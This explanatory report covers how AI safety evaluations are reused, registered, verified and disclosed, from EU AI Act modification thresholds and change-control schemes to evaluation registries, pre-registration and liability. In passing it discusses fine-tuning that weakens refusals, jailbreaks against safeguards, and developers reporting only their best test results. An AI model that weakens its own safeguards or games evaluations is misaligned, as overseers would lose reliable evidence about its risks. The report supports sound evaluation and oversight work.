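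Someone who modifies another provider's model, such as the hospital fine-tuning model A, becomes a provider under the law only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guideline is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The hospital's fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the compute used to train model A. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the hospital can compare the amounts of data. If the developer trained model A on 10 trillion tokens, the hospital would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion to exceed a third. Training on 10 million tokens of leaflets three times would total 30 million tokens, or 0.0003%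 of the original amount.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it should instead use a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. A modifier who uses more compute than the threshold must document the change and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models, including evaluation.

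These thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't indicate whether an old safety result still holds. As shown earlier, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) likewise criticizes compute thresholds in general for missing changes that remove safeguards with little compute. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet its criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

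Williams and colleagues sketch a test more closely tied to safety. If the law already regulates the original model, anyone who knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards would have to register the change. So would anyone with other reasons to think the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. They would have to show that the change hadn't raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with the added risk. This test would catch deliberate removal of safeguards at any scale but would be worse at catching accidental damage, because a hospital that never retested its fine-tuned model might have no reason to suspect a problem.

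The Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, which are those used for certain sensitive purposes or built into certain regulated products. These systems need a new conformity assessment (the check that they meet the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count.

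Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. So can someone who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy. Suppose the hospital bought an assistant to answer general questions and then used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model's weights had not changed. This part of the law fits the evidence on deployment well, since a new purpose can undermine an old evaluation result as much as a new model can.

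A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates, which appear below with those for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, new releases | In force since 2 August 2025, with enforcement and fines since 2 August 2026 |
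| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems classified by their use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

It is hard to predict which changes will count as substantial. The AI Office was still working on guidelines for this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

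### How older schemes reuse approvals

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have dealt with similar questions for decades. Williams and colleagues describe how the EU and UK classify changes to an approved drug. A manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, such as a slight adjustment to production, but needs approval before making a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that copies a drug must show its version is equivalent to the original, for example in its active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

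In aviation, anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, such as a company fitting winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. The company must test the effect on the whole aircraft, because the regulator approves the combination and not just the new part. The original certificate still covers the rest of the design, but the regulator may require a new one if the change is extensive enough. Under US supplemental certificates, the installer commonly has to check that the modification is compatible with others already on the aircraft. The hospital similarly needs to test fine-tuning, compression and new tools together.

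The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before they happen. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it plans, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its fracture-detection software whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner, and to release each version only if it finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of images. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours.

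The closest parallel to a shared registry is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Agencies once assessed the same services separately, but under FedRAMP a provider goes through one security assessment and agencies reuse the results. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate, though each agency still decides whether to use the service and remains responsible for its own security. An agency can ask for more if it can show a need. The provider must keep monitoring its security, and a significant change can require further assessment.

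| Scheme | What it accepts | What ends or limits the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A developer's comparison with a reference model | The reference model loses its status, or the new model changes materially |
| EU and UK drug changes | The original approval, for minor changes | A change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness |
| Supplemental type certificate | The original certificate, plus tests of the modification and its effects | An extensive redesign, or an aircraft the certificate doesn't cover |
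| FDA change plan | Tests and pass marks agreed in advance | A failed test, or a change outside the plan |
| FedRAMP | One security assessment for many agencies | A significant change, poor monitoring results or an agency's additional needs |

The FDA's approach may suit the hospital best. The hospital could agree with model A's developer on which updates it will accept, which questions each updated model must answer and how many failures the hospital will tolerate. FedRAMP's presumption would be harder to copy because it depends on every provider meeting the same requirements, and no registry described so far sets any for safety.

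### What these schemes have that AI lacks

Aviation regulators can separate minor changes from major ones because they know which properties to check. Williams and colleagues explain that a minor change has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, which engineers can measure or calculate from the design. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, in which a small change to the weights may affect answers on unrelated subjects. Kaya's compression experiments suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects.

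Drug regulators also expect a factory to make every batch alike, but rerunning the same fine-tuning recipe can produce one model that works and another that fails. Choi and colleagues found two model cards that disclosed that the published model was the best of three runs. Approving a recipe on that basis would be like approving a factory based on its best batch. A regulator could still approve the exact checkpoint, but it would have less reason than a drug regulator to expect the next one to be equally good.

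Older industries know many of their failure modes from accidents and inspections. Aircraft inspectors, for example, look for fatigue cracks where earlier aircraft developed them. AI evaluators know some common failures, such as jailbreaks, but models change quickly, and a rare harm may never have appeared in testing. Judging by their published policies, most developers are also poorly prepared to look for unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these policies, and most received close to zero for commitments to identify new kinds of risk.

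These differences matter less for narrow software. A fracture detector has one task, and its errors are easy to count, so the FDA and the manufacturer can agree on a useful test in advance. The hospital's assistant can fail in many ways, and a test plan agreed in advance would cover only the failures someone had thought of. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its rule on similar models is weakest where it allows short benchmarks to replace open-ended testing by outside evaluators.

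### Company triggers and annual audits

Companies that signed the EU Code have committed to specific triggers for a new evaluation. Under the European Commission's text, a developer must set points at which it runs quick tests, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or a change in who can use the model. It must repeat the full process and update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, different uses and a serious incident. Better evaluation methods can also be a reason, so a result may need replacing even if the model hasn't changed. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

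Developers' own policies tend to leave more room for judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and major changes in how OpenAI offered an existing one, such as releasing the weights, if these changes made an earlier report inapplicable. It covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. OpenAI therefore had to judge how significant a change was before it knew whether the policy required a full evaluation.

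Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed that way. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and built it around periodic risk reports instead.

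Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They found many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" where outsiders would want a firm commitment. The scores cover only the written policies, some of which have changed since, and don't measure what companies do. Still, a buyer can't safely assume that a developer has re-evaluated a new version just because its policy mentions re-evaluation.

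Laws increasingly give companies' safety frameworks some force. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Vaguer triggers in a company's policy will make it harder to prove that the company ignored them.

Illinois SB 315 adds a calendar-based trigger, an annual audit starting in 2028. This helps because nobody has to notice a change or admit that it was significant. Whether the audits help determine if old results can be reused will depend on what auditors examine. If they only check whether a company followed its own procedures, an old test result could pass the audit without anyone repeating the test. A year is also a long time between audits if the developer updates the model every month.

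### Saving effort, and letting small changes add up

The case for accepting earlier evaluations is strong when a developer releases many versions. Suppose it releases one major model and ten minor versions in a year. If each takes 20 business days to test, an outside team would need 220 business days to test all eleven, close to a full working year. If the ten minor versions qualified as similarly safe, the team would need only 20 days and could spend the other 200 looking for risks nobody has tested for. Requiring a full evaluation for every change could also delay security fixes and improvements to safeguards.

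The opposing argument is that small losses add up, as they did over five updates in an earlier example. The table extends that example to ten successive versions of model A, under a rule that allows each version to be up to 1 percentage point worse than the one before. It assumes that each version is worse by the full point and answers its own sample of 2,000 questions, and that the measured rates match the true ones.

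| Version | Failure rate | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Rise since previous version, in standard errors | Rise since tested version, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | 2% | 20 | | |
| 1 | 3% | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 40 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 7% | 70 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 12% | 120 | 1.0 | 12.6 |

Version 10 gives harmful advice six times as often as the version the laboratory tested, yet every version complied with the rule. Ordinary significance tests between consecutive versions wouldn't help much either, because from version 2 onwards each rise is less than about two standard errors and could easily be chance. Comparing version 10 with the tested version would leave no doubt that the rate had risen.

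Many real versions will improve. But a developer has little reason to spend money on staying well inside an allowance, and one that optimises for speed or helpfulness may repeatedly use up the allowance without intending to. The baseline can also drift across a whole industry. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken together.

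The EU Code seems to allow a chain of models in which each is accepted as similarly safe to the one before. A similarly safe model must still go through the rest of the full process, but nothing in the European Commission's text expressly prevents it from becoming the reference model for the next version. Each version could then be slightly more capable than the last without outside evaluators assessing any of them. The developer must still compare every model with fixed risk limits, including a safety margin, which should stop the chain at some point. However, the developer runs those tests and sets those limits itself.

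The Code also removes one of its time limits in a case where small changes could accumulate. Developers must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but not for a model that counts as similarly safe on every identified risk. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would still apply if it covered the evaluations themselves, but with monthly releases, all ten versions in the example could come out between two audits.

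Keeping the baseline fixed, as suggested earlier for the hospital, would solve most of the problem. US law does this when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with an existing one. The manufacturer may use only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed later under a change plan. Anthropic's 2024 policy also counted improvements from the last comprehensive assessment. If model A were allowed a total of 1 percentage point since its last full evaluation, version 1 would use all of it. Version 2 would need a full evaluation, and somebody would have to decide openly whether a 4% failure rate was acceptable.

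A fixed baseline becomes less useful with age, as patients start asking about things the old test never covered. Someone then has to choose a new baseline and test it fully. Registries could show how much a model has changed since its last full test. EU food law requires a business to know who supplied a product and who received it. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, under which anyone who modifies a model would record the original and the changes. If the record for version 10 also named the last version to be fully evaluated, the hospital would know that the model had gone through ten sets of changes since then.

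## Rules for adding, correcting and reading records

Registries need rules for both writing and reading records. A history of model A's ten sets of changes would be useful to the hospital only if nobody could quietly rewrite or omit a record. The hospital must also be able to read enough of each record to use it, but some contents, such as a working jailbreak, would be dangerous to publish.

### How Every Eval Ever handles errors and disputes

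Every Eval Ever has three roles. Contributors submit records, converters and proposals. Community reviewers are volunteer experts who comment on proposed changes to the schema. Core maintainers run the registry and have the final say when people disagree. One person can hold more than one role, and a contributor can become a maintainer after several contributions if the community agrees.

According to Batzner and colleagues, maintainers can accept an ordinary record as soon as it passes validation. Bigger decisions, such as a new policy on duplicates, need a written proposal and open discussion. Maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, they follow the majority and record the objections in the change log.

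After maintainers accept a record, nobody may change its contents, because other people may already have used them in an analysis. Maintainers can only add labels and links. In the hospital example, the rules would work like this:

| What happens | What the maintainers do | What users can still see |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory typed 0.002 instead of 0.02 | Accept a corrected record and link the two | Both records, with the old one marked as superseded |
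| The laboratory tested the wrong model by mistake | Mark the record as retracted and give a short reason | The record and the reason |
| A second laboratory reports 6% instead of 2% | Keep both records | Both results, with whatever settings each laboratory gave |
| The developer objects to the laboratory's method | Mark the record as disputed and link to the discussion | The record, the objection and any new result |

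Keeping incorrect records visible makes mistakes harder to hide and lets researchers repeat old analyses exactly. But the rules include no way to warn people who have already relied on a record. If the hospital downloaded the 0.002 figure in October and the laboratory corrected it in November, the hospital would learn of the error only by checking the record again. It should therefore save the record's identifier and use it to look for corrections before every major decision. The registry could also offer alerts at little cost.

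A program that compares thousands of scores could also easily miss the label for disputes, because maintainers put it in `additional_details`, the same open field that holds safeguards and system prompts. A registry used for safety decisions should give the label its own field.

Batzner and colleagues give an invented example of a dispute over a record. A contributor copies results for an AI agent from a public leaderboard, and the records pass validation. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the harness and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the original entry because it was the authoritative public result at the time. Both sides agree on what the record contains, so the schema can't resolve the dispute. Without deciding which result is right, the maintainers keep the original, mark it as disputed, link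 to the argument and invite the developers to submit a result from the current harness.

The registry had not yet had a real dispute over data when Batzner and colleagues described these rules, so nobody knows how well they work. The invented case is also an easy one, because the developers are asking for a lower score. In safety testing, objections are more likely to come from developers who want people to ignore a bad result. If any objection earns a "disputed" label, a developer could easily attach one to every unfavourable record. The registry could discourage this by requiring a specific reason with evidence, naming the objector and removing the label if the objector doesn't answer questions within a set time.

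The hospital has to act on one number or the other, so it can't leave a dispute open as the maintainers do. If two sound tests gave 2% and 6% and nobody could explain the difference, it would be safer to plan for 6% until a retest settled the question.

### What makes a record trustworthy

A record can pass every check on its form and still describe a test that was run badly or not at all. Several measures can increase trust in a record, but each proves something fairly narrow.

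| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of independence | Who owns and pays the evaluator | That the evaluator had enough skill or access |
| Digital signature | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | That the test was sound, or even took place |
| Linked log | That nobody has removed or altered entries since signing | That the evaluator didn't keep a second log |
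| Verifiable hardware | Which program and which model produced the answers | That the questions and the scoring were good |
| Registration of auditors | Who the auditor is, and where to complain | That the auditor is competent |
| Accreditation of auditors | That an outside body has checked the auditor's methods | That the auditor did this particular test well |

#### Independence and access

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and finds that 68% were the developers' own. Some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The paper covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclosed, so there may be more.

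*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, proposes a minimum standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should also have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the access they had. Some of the more than 100 signatories would gain work from more outside testing, but the conditions are sensible, and a registry could include a field for each of them.

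Evaluators who are independent of AI companies can end up with less access to their models. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power, with no uniform rules to back outside evaluators when they deal with AI companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. They add that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

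Recent agreements show how much evaluators' access can vary. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. A hospital that saw only "independent evaluator" in a record could not tell what kind of access the evaluator had.

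On the web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each of its model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". For example, its evaluation of GPT-5 is labelled "Partnership", and its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is labelled "No company involvement". These labels are more informative than Every Eval Ever's "independent party", though they don't show who paid. A safety registry could use four short questions to record who paid for the test, who chose the questions, what the evaluator could see, and whether the developer could delay or edit the report.

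#### Signatures, logs and hardware

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key. The laboratory computes a short code from its finished record and uses the secret key to turn that code into a signature. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changed 0.02 to 0.002 in the record, the code would change and the check would fail.

Checking the signature shows that the holder of the laboratory's key signed exactly this file. The laboratory could still have asked poor questions, used a careless judge or invented all 2,000 answers. The signature doesn't reliably show when the test took place either, because the laboratory can enter any date. An independent timestamp would prove that the file existed by a certain time.

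A linked log extends the same idea to individual answers. The software gives each entry a code computed from the entry before it. If the laboratory signs the last code and someone then deletes answer 700, the code on answer 701 no longer matches the entry before it. A contributor therefore couldn't quietly drop some of the 40 failures after the laboratory had signed, but the laboratory could still run the whole test twice and sign only the better log.

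Verifiable hardware can provide evidence that the test took place. Some processors have a protected area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor can issue a signed statement that identifies the software and data it loaded there. If the harness and the model both ran in that area, the hospital could confirm that a particular set of weights produced the answers. The test could also run without the laboratory seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions.

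The hospital would have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have broken several protections of this kind. The statement would also cover only what ran in the protected area. If model A's output filter ran elsewhere, the hospital would have proof about the model but not about the whole system. The hospital would still need one of the identity checks described earlier to learn whether the public service still ran the same model.

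A signature and a linked log are probably enough for the hospital's ordinary test, because a laboratory with a reputation to protect is more likely to make a mistake than to invent 2,000 answers. Verifiable hardware is more useful when neither side trusts the other, such as when a government tests a foreign company's model.

#### Registering and accrediting auditors

Signatures are more useful if someone has checked who holds the key. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. As drafted, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A registry could link each signature to the signer's entry in a register like this.

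Enrolment would make auditors easier to hold to account, but it wouldn't test their ability. Accreditation does test ability, because an outside body examines the auditor's staff, methods and equipment. Testing laboratories in other fields already seek accreditation under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but AI has nothing as well established. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

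Accreditation could also make weak tests look official. An accredited laboratory that followed a bad protocol perfectly would still produce a bad record. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits are effective only if the evaluations behind them are rigorous and influence decisions.

### Results that nobody submits

The measures above apply only to records that reach the registry. A developer can mislead people without falsifying anything by testing privately and submitting only its best results.

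Suppose a developer has several versions of model A, all with a true failure rate of 2%. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 2,000 questions and submits the version with the lowest measured failure rate. The table shows the failure rate it could expect to report. The last column shows the same for a test of 100 self-harm questions, on which each version's true failure rate is 12%.

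| Versions tested privately | Expected lowest rate, 2,000 questions | Expected lowest rate, 100 self-harm questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 27 | 1.4% | 6% |

All the versions are equally safe, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from chance and selection. The effect is largest in small tests, where scores vary more by chance. With 27 versions, the reported self-harm rate would be about half the true rate, even if every answer behind it were genuine.

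The last row uses 27 because *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The paper argues that developers who can test many versions and publish only the best gain an unfair advantage. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

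The organisers of Chatbot Arena rejected the charge, saying that a developer who chooses to submit more versions than a competitor isn't treating the competitor unfairly. That may answer the complaint about competition, but it doesn't address whether the scores are accurate. Even if every developer could test 27 versions, each published score might still be too high. The table isn't an estimate of Meta's gain, because the real versions presumably differed in quality and some of the best one's advantage may have been genuine.

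Developers can also choose which tests to report. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, complain that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about why the developers included the tests they reported, or whether they ran others and left them out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although these were among the most detailed reports of that spring, each contained useful details about chemical and biological tests that the other two lacked.

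A registry can make selective reporting more misleading because the submitted results look complete. If ten laboratories test a model and the three with the worst results never submit them, a user sees seven reassuring records and no sign that anything is missing. Averaging the seven would make the estimate look more precise without reducing its bias.

### Registering a test in advance

Medicine had the same problem, because drug companies had reason to bury trials that went badly. Most countries now require the methods and analysis plan of a clinical trial to go to a regulator before the trial begins. *PREP-Eval* proposes a similar practice for AI, called pre-registration. It has six phases, which the laboratory in the hospital example could follow like this:

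1. **Goals.** The laboratory decides that it wants to know whether model A gives patients safe advice, and how precise the answer must be.
2. **Design.** It chooses the 2,000 questions, defines "harmful" and names the failure rate as its main measure.
3. **Plan.** It sets a timetable and a budget, then files everything so far in a repository that stamps it with the date.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a small pilot, fixes any faults and then runs the full test.
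5. **Analysis.** It does the calculations it planned, then looks into anything unexpected.
6. **Conclusions.** It reports the results and explains every departure from the plan.

The plan in step 3 makes later changes visible. Suppose model A refused 30 questions and the plan counted refusals as failures. With the 40 harmful answers, the failure rate would be 70 out of 2,000, or 3.5%. If the laboratory then decided to count refusals as passes, the rate would fall to 2%, but the hospital would still know about the 3.5%. There may be good reasons for the change, and Carro and colleagues accept such changes if the evaluator can explain them clearly.

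The AAIMES Network (NAAIMES) also recommends pre-registration. Its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, defines the practice more strictly. Evaluators should document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they set up the model for testing.

An evaluator trying to find the most a model can do may try many prompts and settings. NAAIMES recommends recording every setting tried, including those discarded, and labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. A registry that required these labels could show whether a score came from the only final run or from the best of nine runs.

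NAAIMES also recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting the method, and 20% to 30% for the final score. That would leave 400 to 600 of the hospital test's 2,000 questions for the final score. At a 2% failure rate, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points with 400 questions, compared with 0.31 with all 2,000. A large test can use a smaller share for adjustment, so the laboratory could adjust its method on 200 questions and keep 1,800 for the score.

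Pre-registration has several weaknesses:

- An evaluator could run the test first and file the "plan" afterwards. Carro and colleagues think that public feedback discourages this, because a reviewer may ask for changes that a finished test can't accommodate.
- The plan may be private. A private plan lets a chosen reviewer check the final report, but it doesn't help the hospital if the reviewer says nothing.
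- *PREP-Eval* suits tests with very short deadlines poorly, and its authors admit as much. Many tests before a model's release have exactly such deadlines, like the four days that SecureBio had for OpenAI's Astra.
- Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on five published studies and one hypothetical case. That shows how to fill it in, but it doesn't show that it reduces selective reporting in AI.

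Pre-registration tends to reduce false positives in other sciences, which is still a good reason to try it here. *PREP-Eval* doesn't come with a registry and leaves open who should run one. An existing registry of results could do so by creating a record when the evaluator files the plan and adding the result later. If no result had arrived after, say, 90 days, the registry would show the plan as overdue. The three laboratories with bad results in the earlier example could still decline to publish, but users would see ten plans and seven results.

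For this to work, a registry would have to require a plan, at least for records it labels as suitable for safety decisions. It could still accept other results without the label, which would let it keep the old scores that make up most of Every Eval Ever.

### What evaluators should publish and what they should hold back

The AAIMES Network's guidance on sharing results, which Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote, starts from a preference for openness. Evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should disclose more about systems that could do more harm.

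It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% range for similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may not be better. The same calculation for model A's 12 failures in 100 self-harm questions gives a range of about 7% to 20%. The hospital would plan differently for 7% than for 20%, but "12%" alone doesn't show this range.

The guidance also lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold. The first is dangerous material, such as questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon. Evaluators can instead explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless examples. Second, they should keep successful attack methods from the public, because a full description of a jailbreak shows readers how to use it. Third, they should hold back some test questions, since published ones may end up in a later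 model's training data.

How much detail to release depends on the reader. The guidance distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers or system owners who need to fix problems. A hospital that uses someone else's model fits none of these very well. It might count as a system owner, but it can't repair the model. It needs to know that a jailbreak exists but has no obvious need for the exact wording.

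The table proposes rules for four groups of readers, with deployers (organisations that put a system into use) as a group of their own.

| Contents | Public | Deployers | Vetted researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary scores, by category and with uncertainty | All | All | All | All |
| Model version, settings, safeguards and evaluator's interests | All, except secret details | All that affect the result | All that affect the result | All |
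| Test questions | A few examples | Examples from each relevant category | All, if they agree not to share them | All |
| Transcripts of answers | Short, harmless extracts | Failures relevant to their use, without personal details | All, without personal details | All |
| Dangerous findings | That a problem exists, and how serious it is | What triggers it in general terms, and how to limit the harm | Details needed for an approved project | All |
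| Trade secrets, such as weights or the design of a filter | None | None, unless a contract provides for it | Only what the developer agrees to | What the law entitles them to see |

The tested model's developer should also receive the dangerous findings in full, since only the developer can fix many of them. *PREP-Eval*'s plans can follow the same rules, so that the public sees the main measure and the deadline but not the questions.

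The evaluator can store restricted material outside the public registry and put a code computed from the file in the public record. If a regulator later asked for the transcripts, it could compute the code again and confirm that the evaluator hadn't edited them since. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a vetted researcher. A few volunteer maintainers are poorly placed to check people's backgrounds, but a government institute or a university could do it.

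### What a deployer needs at the least

The hospital can do without many of the details in a full log. To judge whether the 2% applies to its own patients, it needs at least:

- the same details of the model, system prompt, safeguards and scoring rule that it needs to compare two records
- the date of the test, and whether the laboratory tried to get past the safeguards
- the number of questions and failures in each category
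- examples of the failures most relevant to patients
- who paid for the test and what the evaluator could see
- any correction, dispute or known problem that nobody has fixed

The record should include results with and without safeguards when both are available, although Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely evaluate both.

Under NAAIMES's technical guidance, evaluators should keep most of this information, though they need not always publish it. They should store complete logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's verdicts, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also note whether safeguards were on, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect those had. This is consistent with the Canadian advice to keep attack methods from the public, because an evaluator can record a jailbreak in full and restrict who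 reads it.

The July guidance doesn't formally apply to the hospital's test, though. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Its advice on keeping logs would work equally well for those tests, but a laboratory couldn't claim that following the guidance made a safety test adequate. AISI reports that the network will next focus particularly on agents.

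The list of minimum contents doesn't include all 2,000 questions. The hospital needs them to retest its finished system, but the laboratory wants to keep them secret, so the laboratory could run the questions on the hospital's system itself and report only the results by category, with a few examples. The hospital would give the laboratory temporary access and pay for generating and grading the answers. This would cost more than downloading a file but much less than writing a new test.

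### Weighing openness against secrecy

Open records let outsiders find mistakes. Researchers could trace the blank answers in HELM's official records only because HELM had published its files and source code. If HELM had released only the scores, the model's zero on that test would have looked like a real result. Secrecy would also have hidden the error in the lm-eval-harness converter, which turned missing scores into zeros.

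The case for secrecy is strongest for a small part of most records, such as a working method of making a pathogen or removing a model's safeguards. Publishing such a method does more harm than the extra scrutiny does good. That doesn't justify withholding the evaluator's name, the number of trials or the failure rate. If an organisation withholds the whole method of a safety evaluation, everyone else has to take its conclusion on trust, and a mistake in the method may go unnoticed for years.

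There is little public evidence that developers reliably fix problems quietly, although the expectation that they will is one argument for keeping dangerous findings private. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The researchers looked for a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

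Companies may have fixed many of these problems without announcing it or without crediting the evaluator, so the 86% isn't a rate of inaction. But a deployer can't tell whether a problem was quietly fixed or not fixed at all. The Belfer Center also found that 40 of 211 findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one of those involved binding action.

A registry could record how developers respond to dangerous findings. When an evaluator reports one, the developer would receive the details at once, deployers would receive a warning, and the public would see that a problem exists but not its details. After a fixed period, the registry would show whether the developer had replied, whether it had fixed the problem, and whether anyone had retested the fix. Software security researchers commonly allow about 90 days before they publish a flaw. Some dangerous findings about AI should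 stay secret for longer, but the registry would never need to hide that a developer had not replied.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. If each report went into a registry, readers could spot a late or missing one after three months.

### Who answers for a faulty record

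Suppose the laboratory's grading program counted blank and cut-off answers as harmless, and model A's true failure rate was 6%. The hospital relied on the recorded 2%, and a patient was harmed after following bad advice. The hospital, the model's developer, the laboratory and the registry could each blame another. No court appears to have decided a case about an AI evaluation record, so any prediction about who would be liable has to draw on related law.

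The patient's most natural claim would be against the hospital, which owes its patients reasonable care whatever the registry contained. A sound record could help the hospital show that it had been careful, but would help much less if the hospital had ignored a "disputed" label or relied on a test of general questions to assess a mental health service.

The developer may be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, so a hospital that fine-tuned model A might be liable for harm caused by the modified model. The directive doesn't list evaluators or registries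 among the businesses it makes liable, and it doesn't count information as a product.

Claims against the laboratory would therefore probably depend on negligence or a contract. Courts have long hesitated to make people liable to every stranger who relies on their work. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the UK's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. The audit was meant to help the shareholders as a group oversee the company's management, not to guide investment decisions. A laboratory that tested model A for a research paper could make much the same argument against a hospital it had never heard of.

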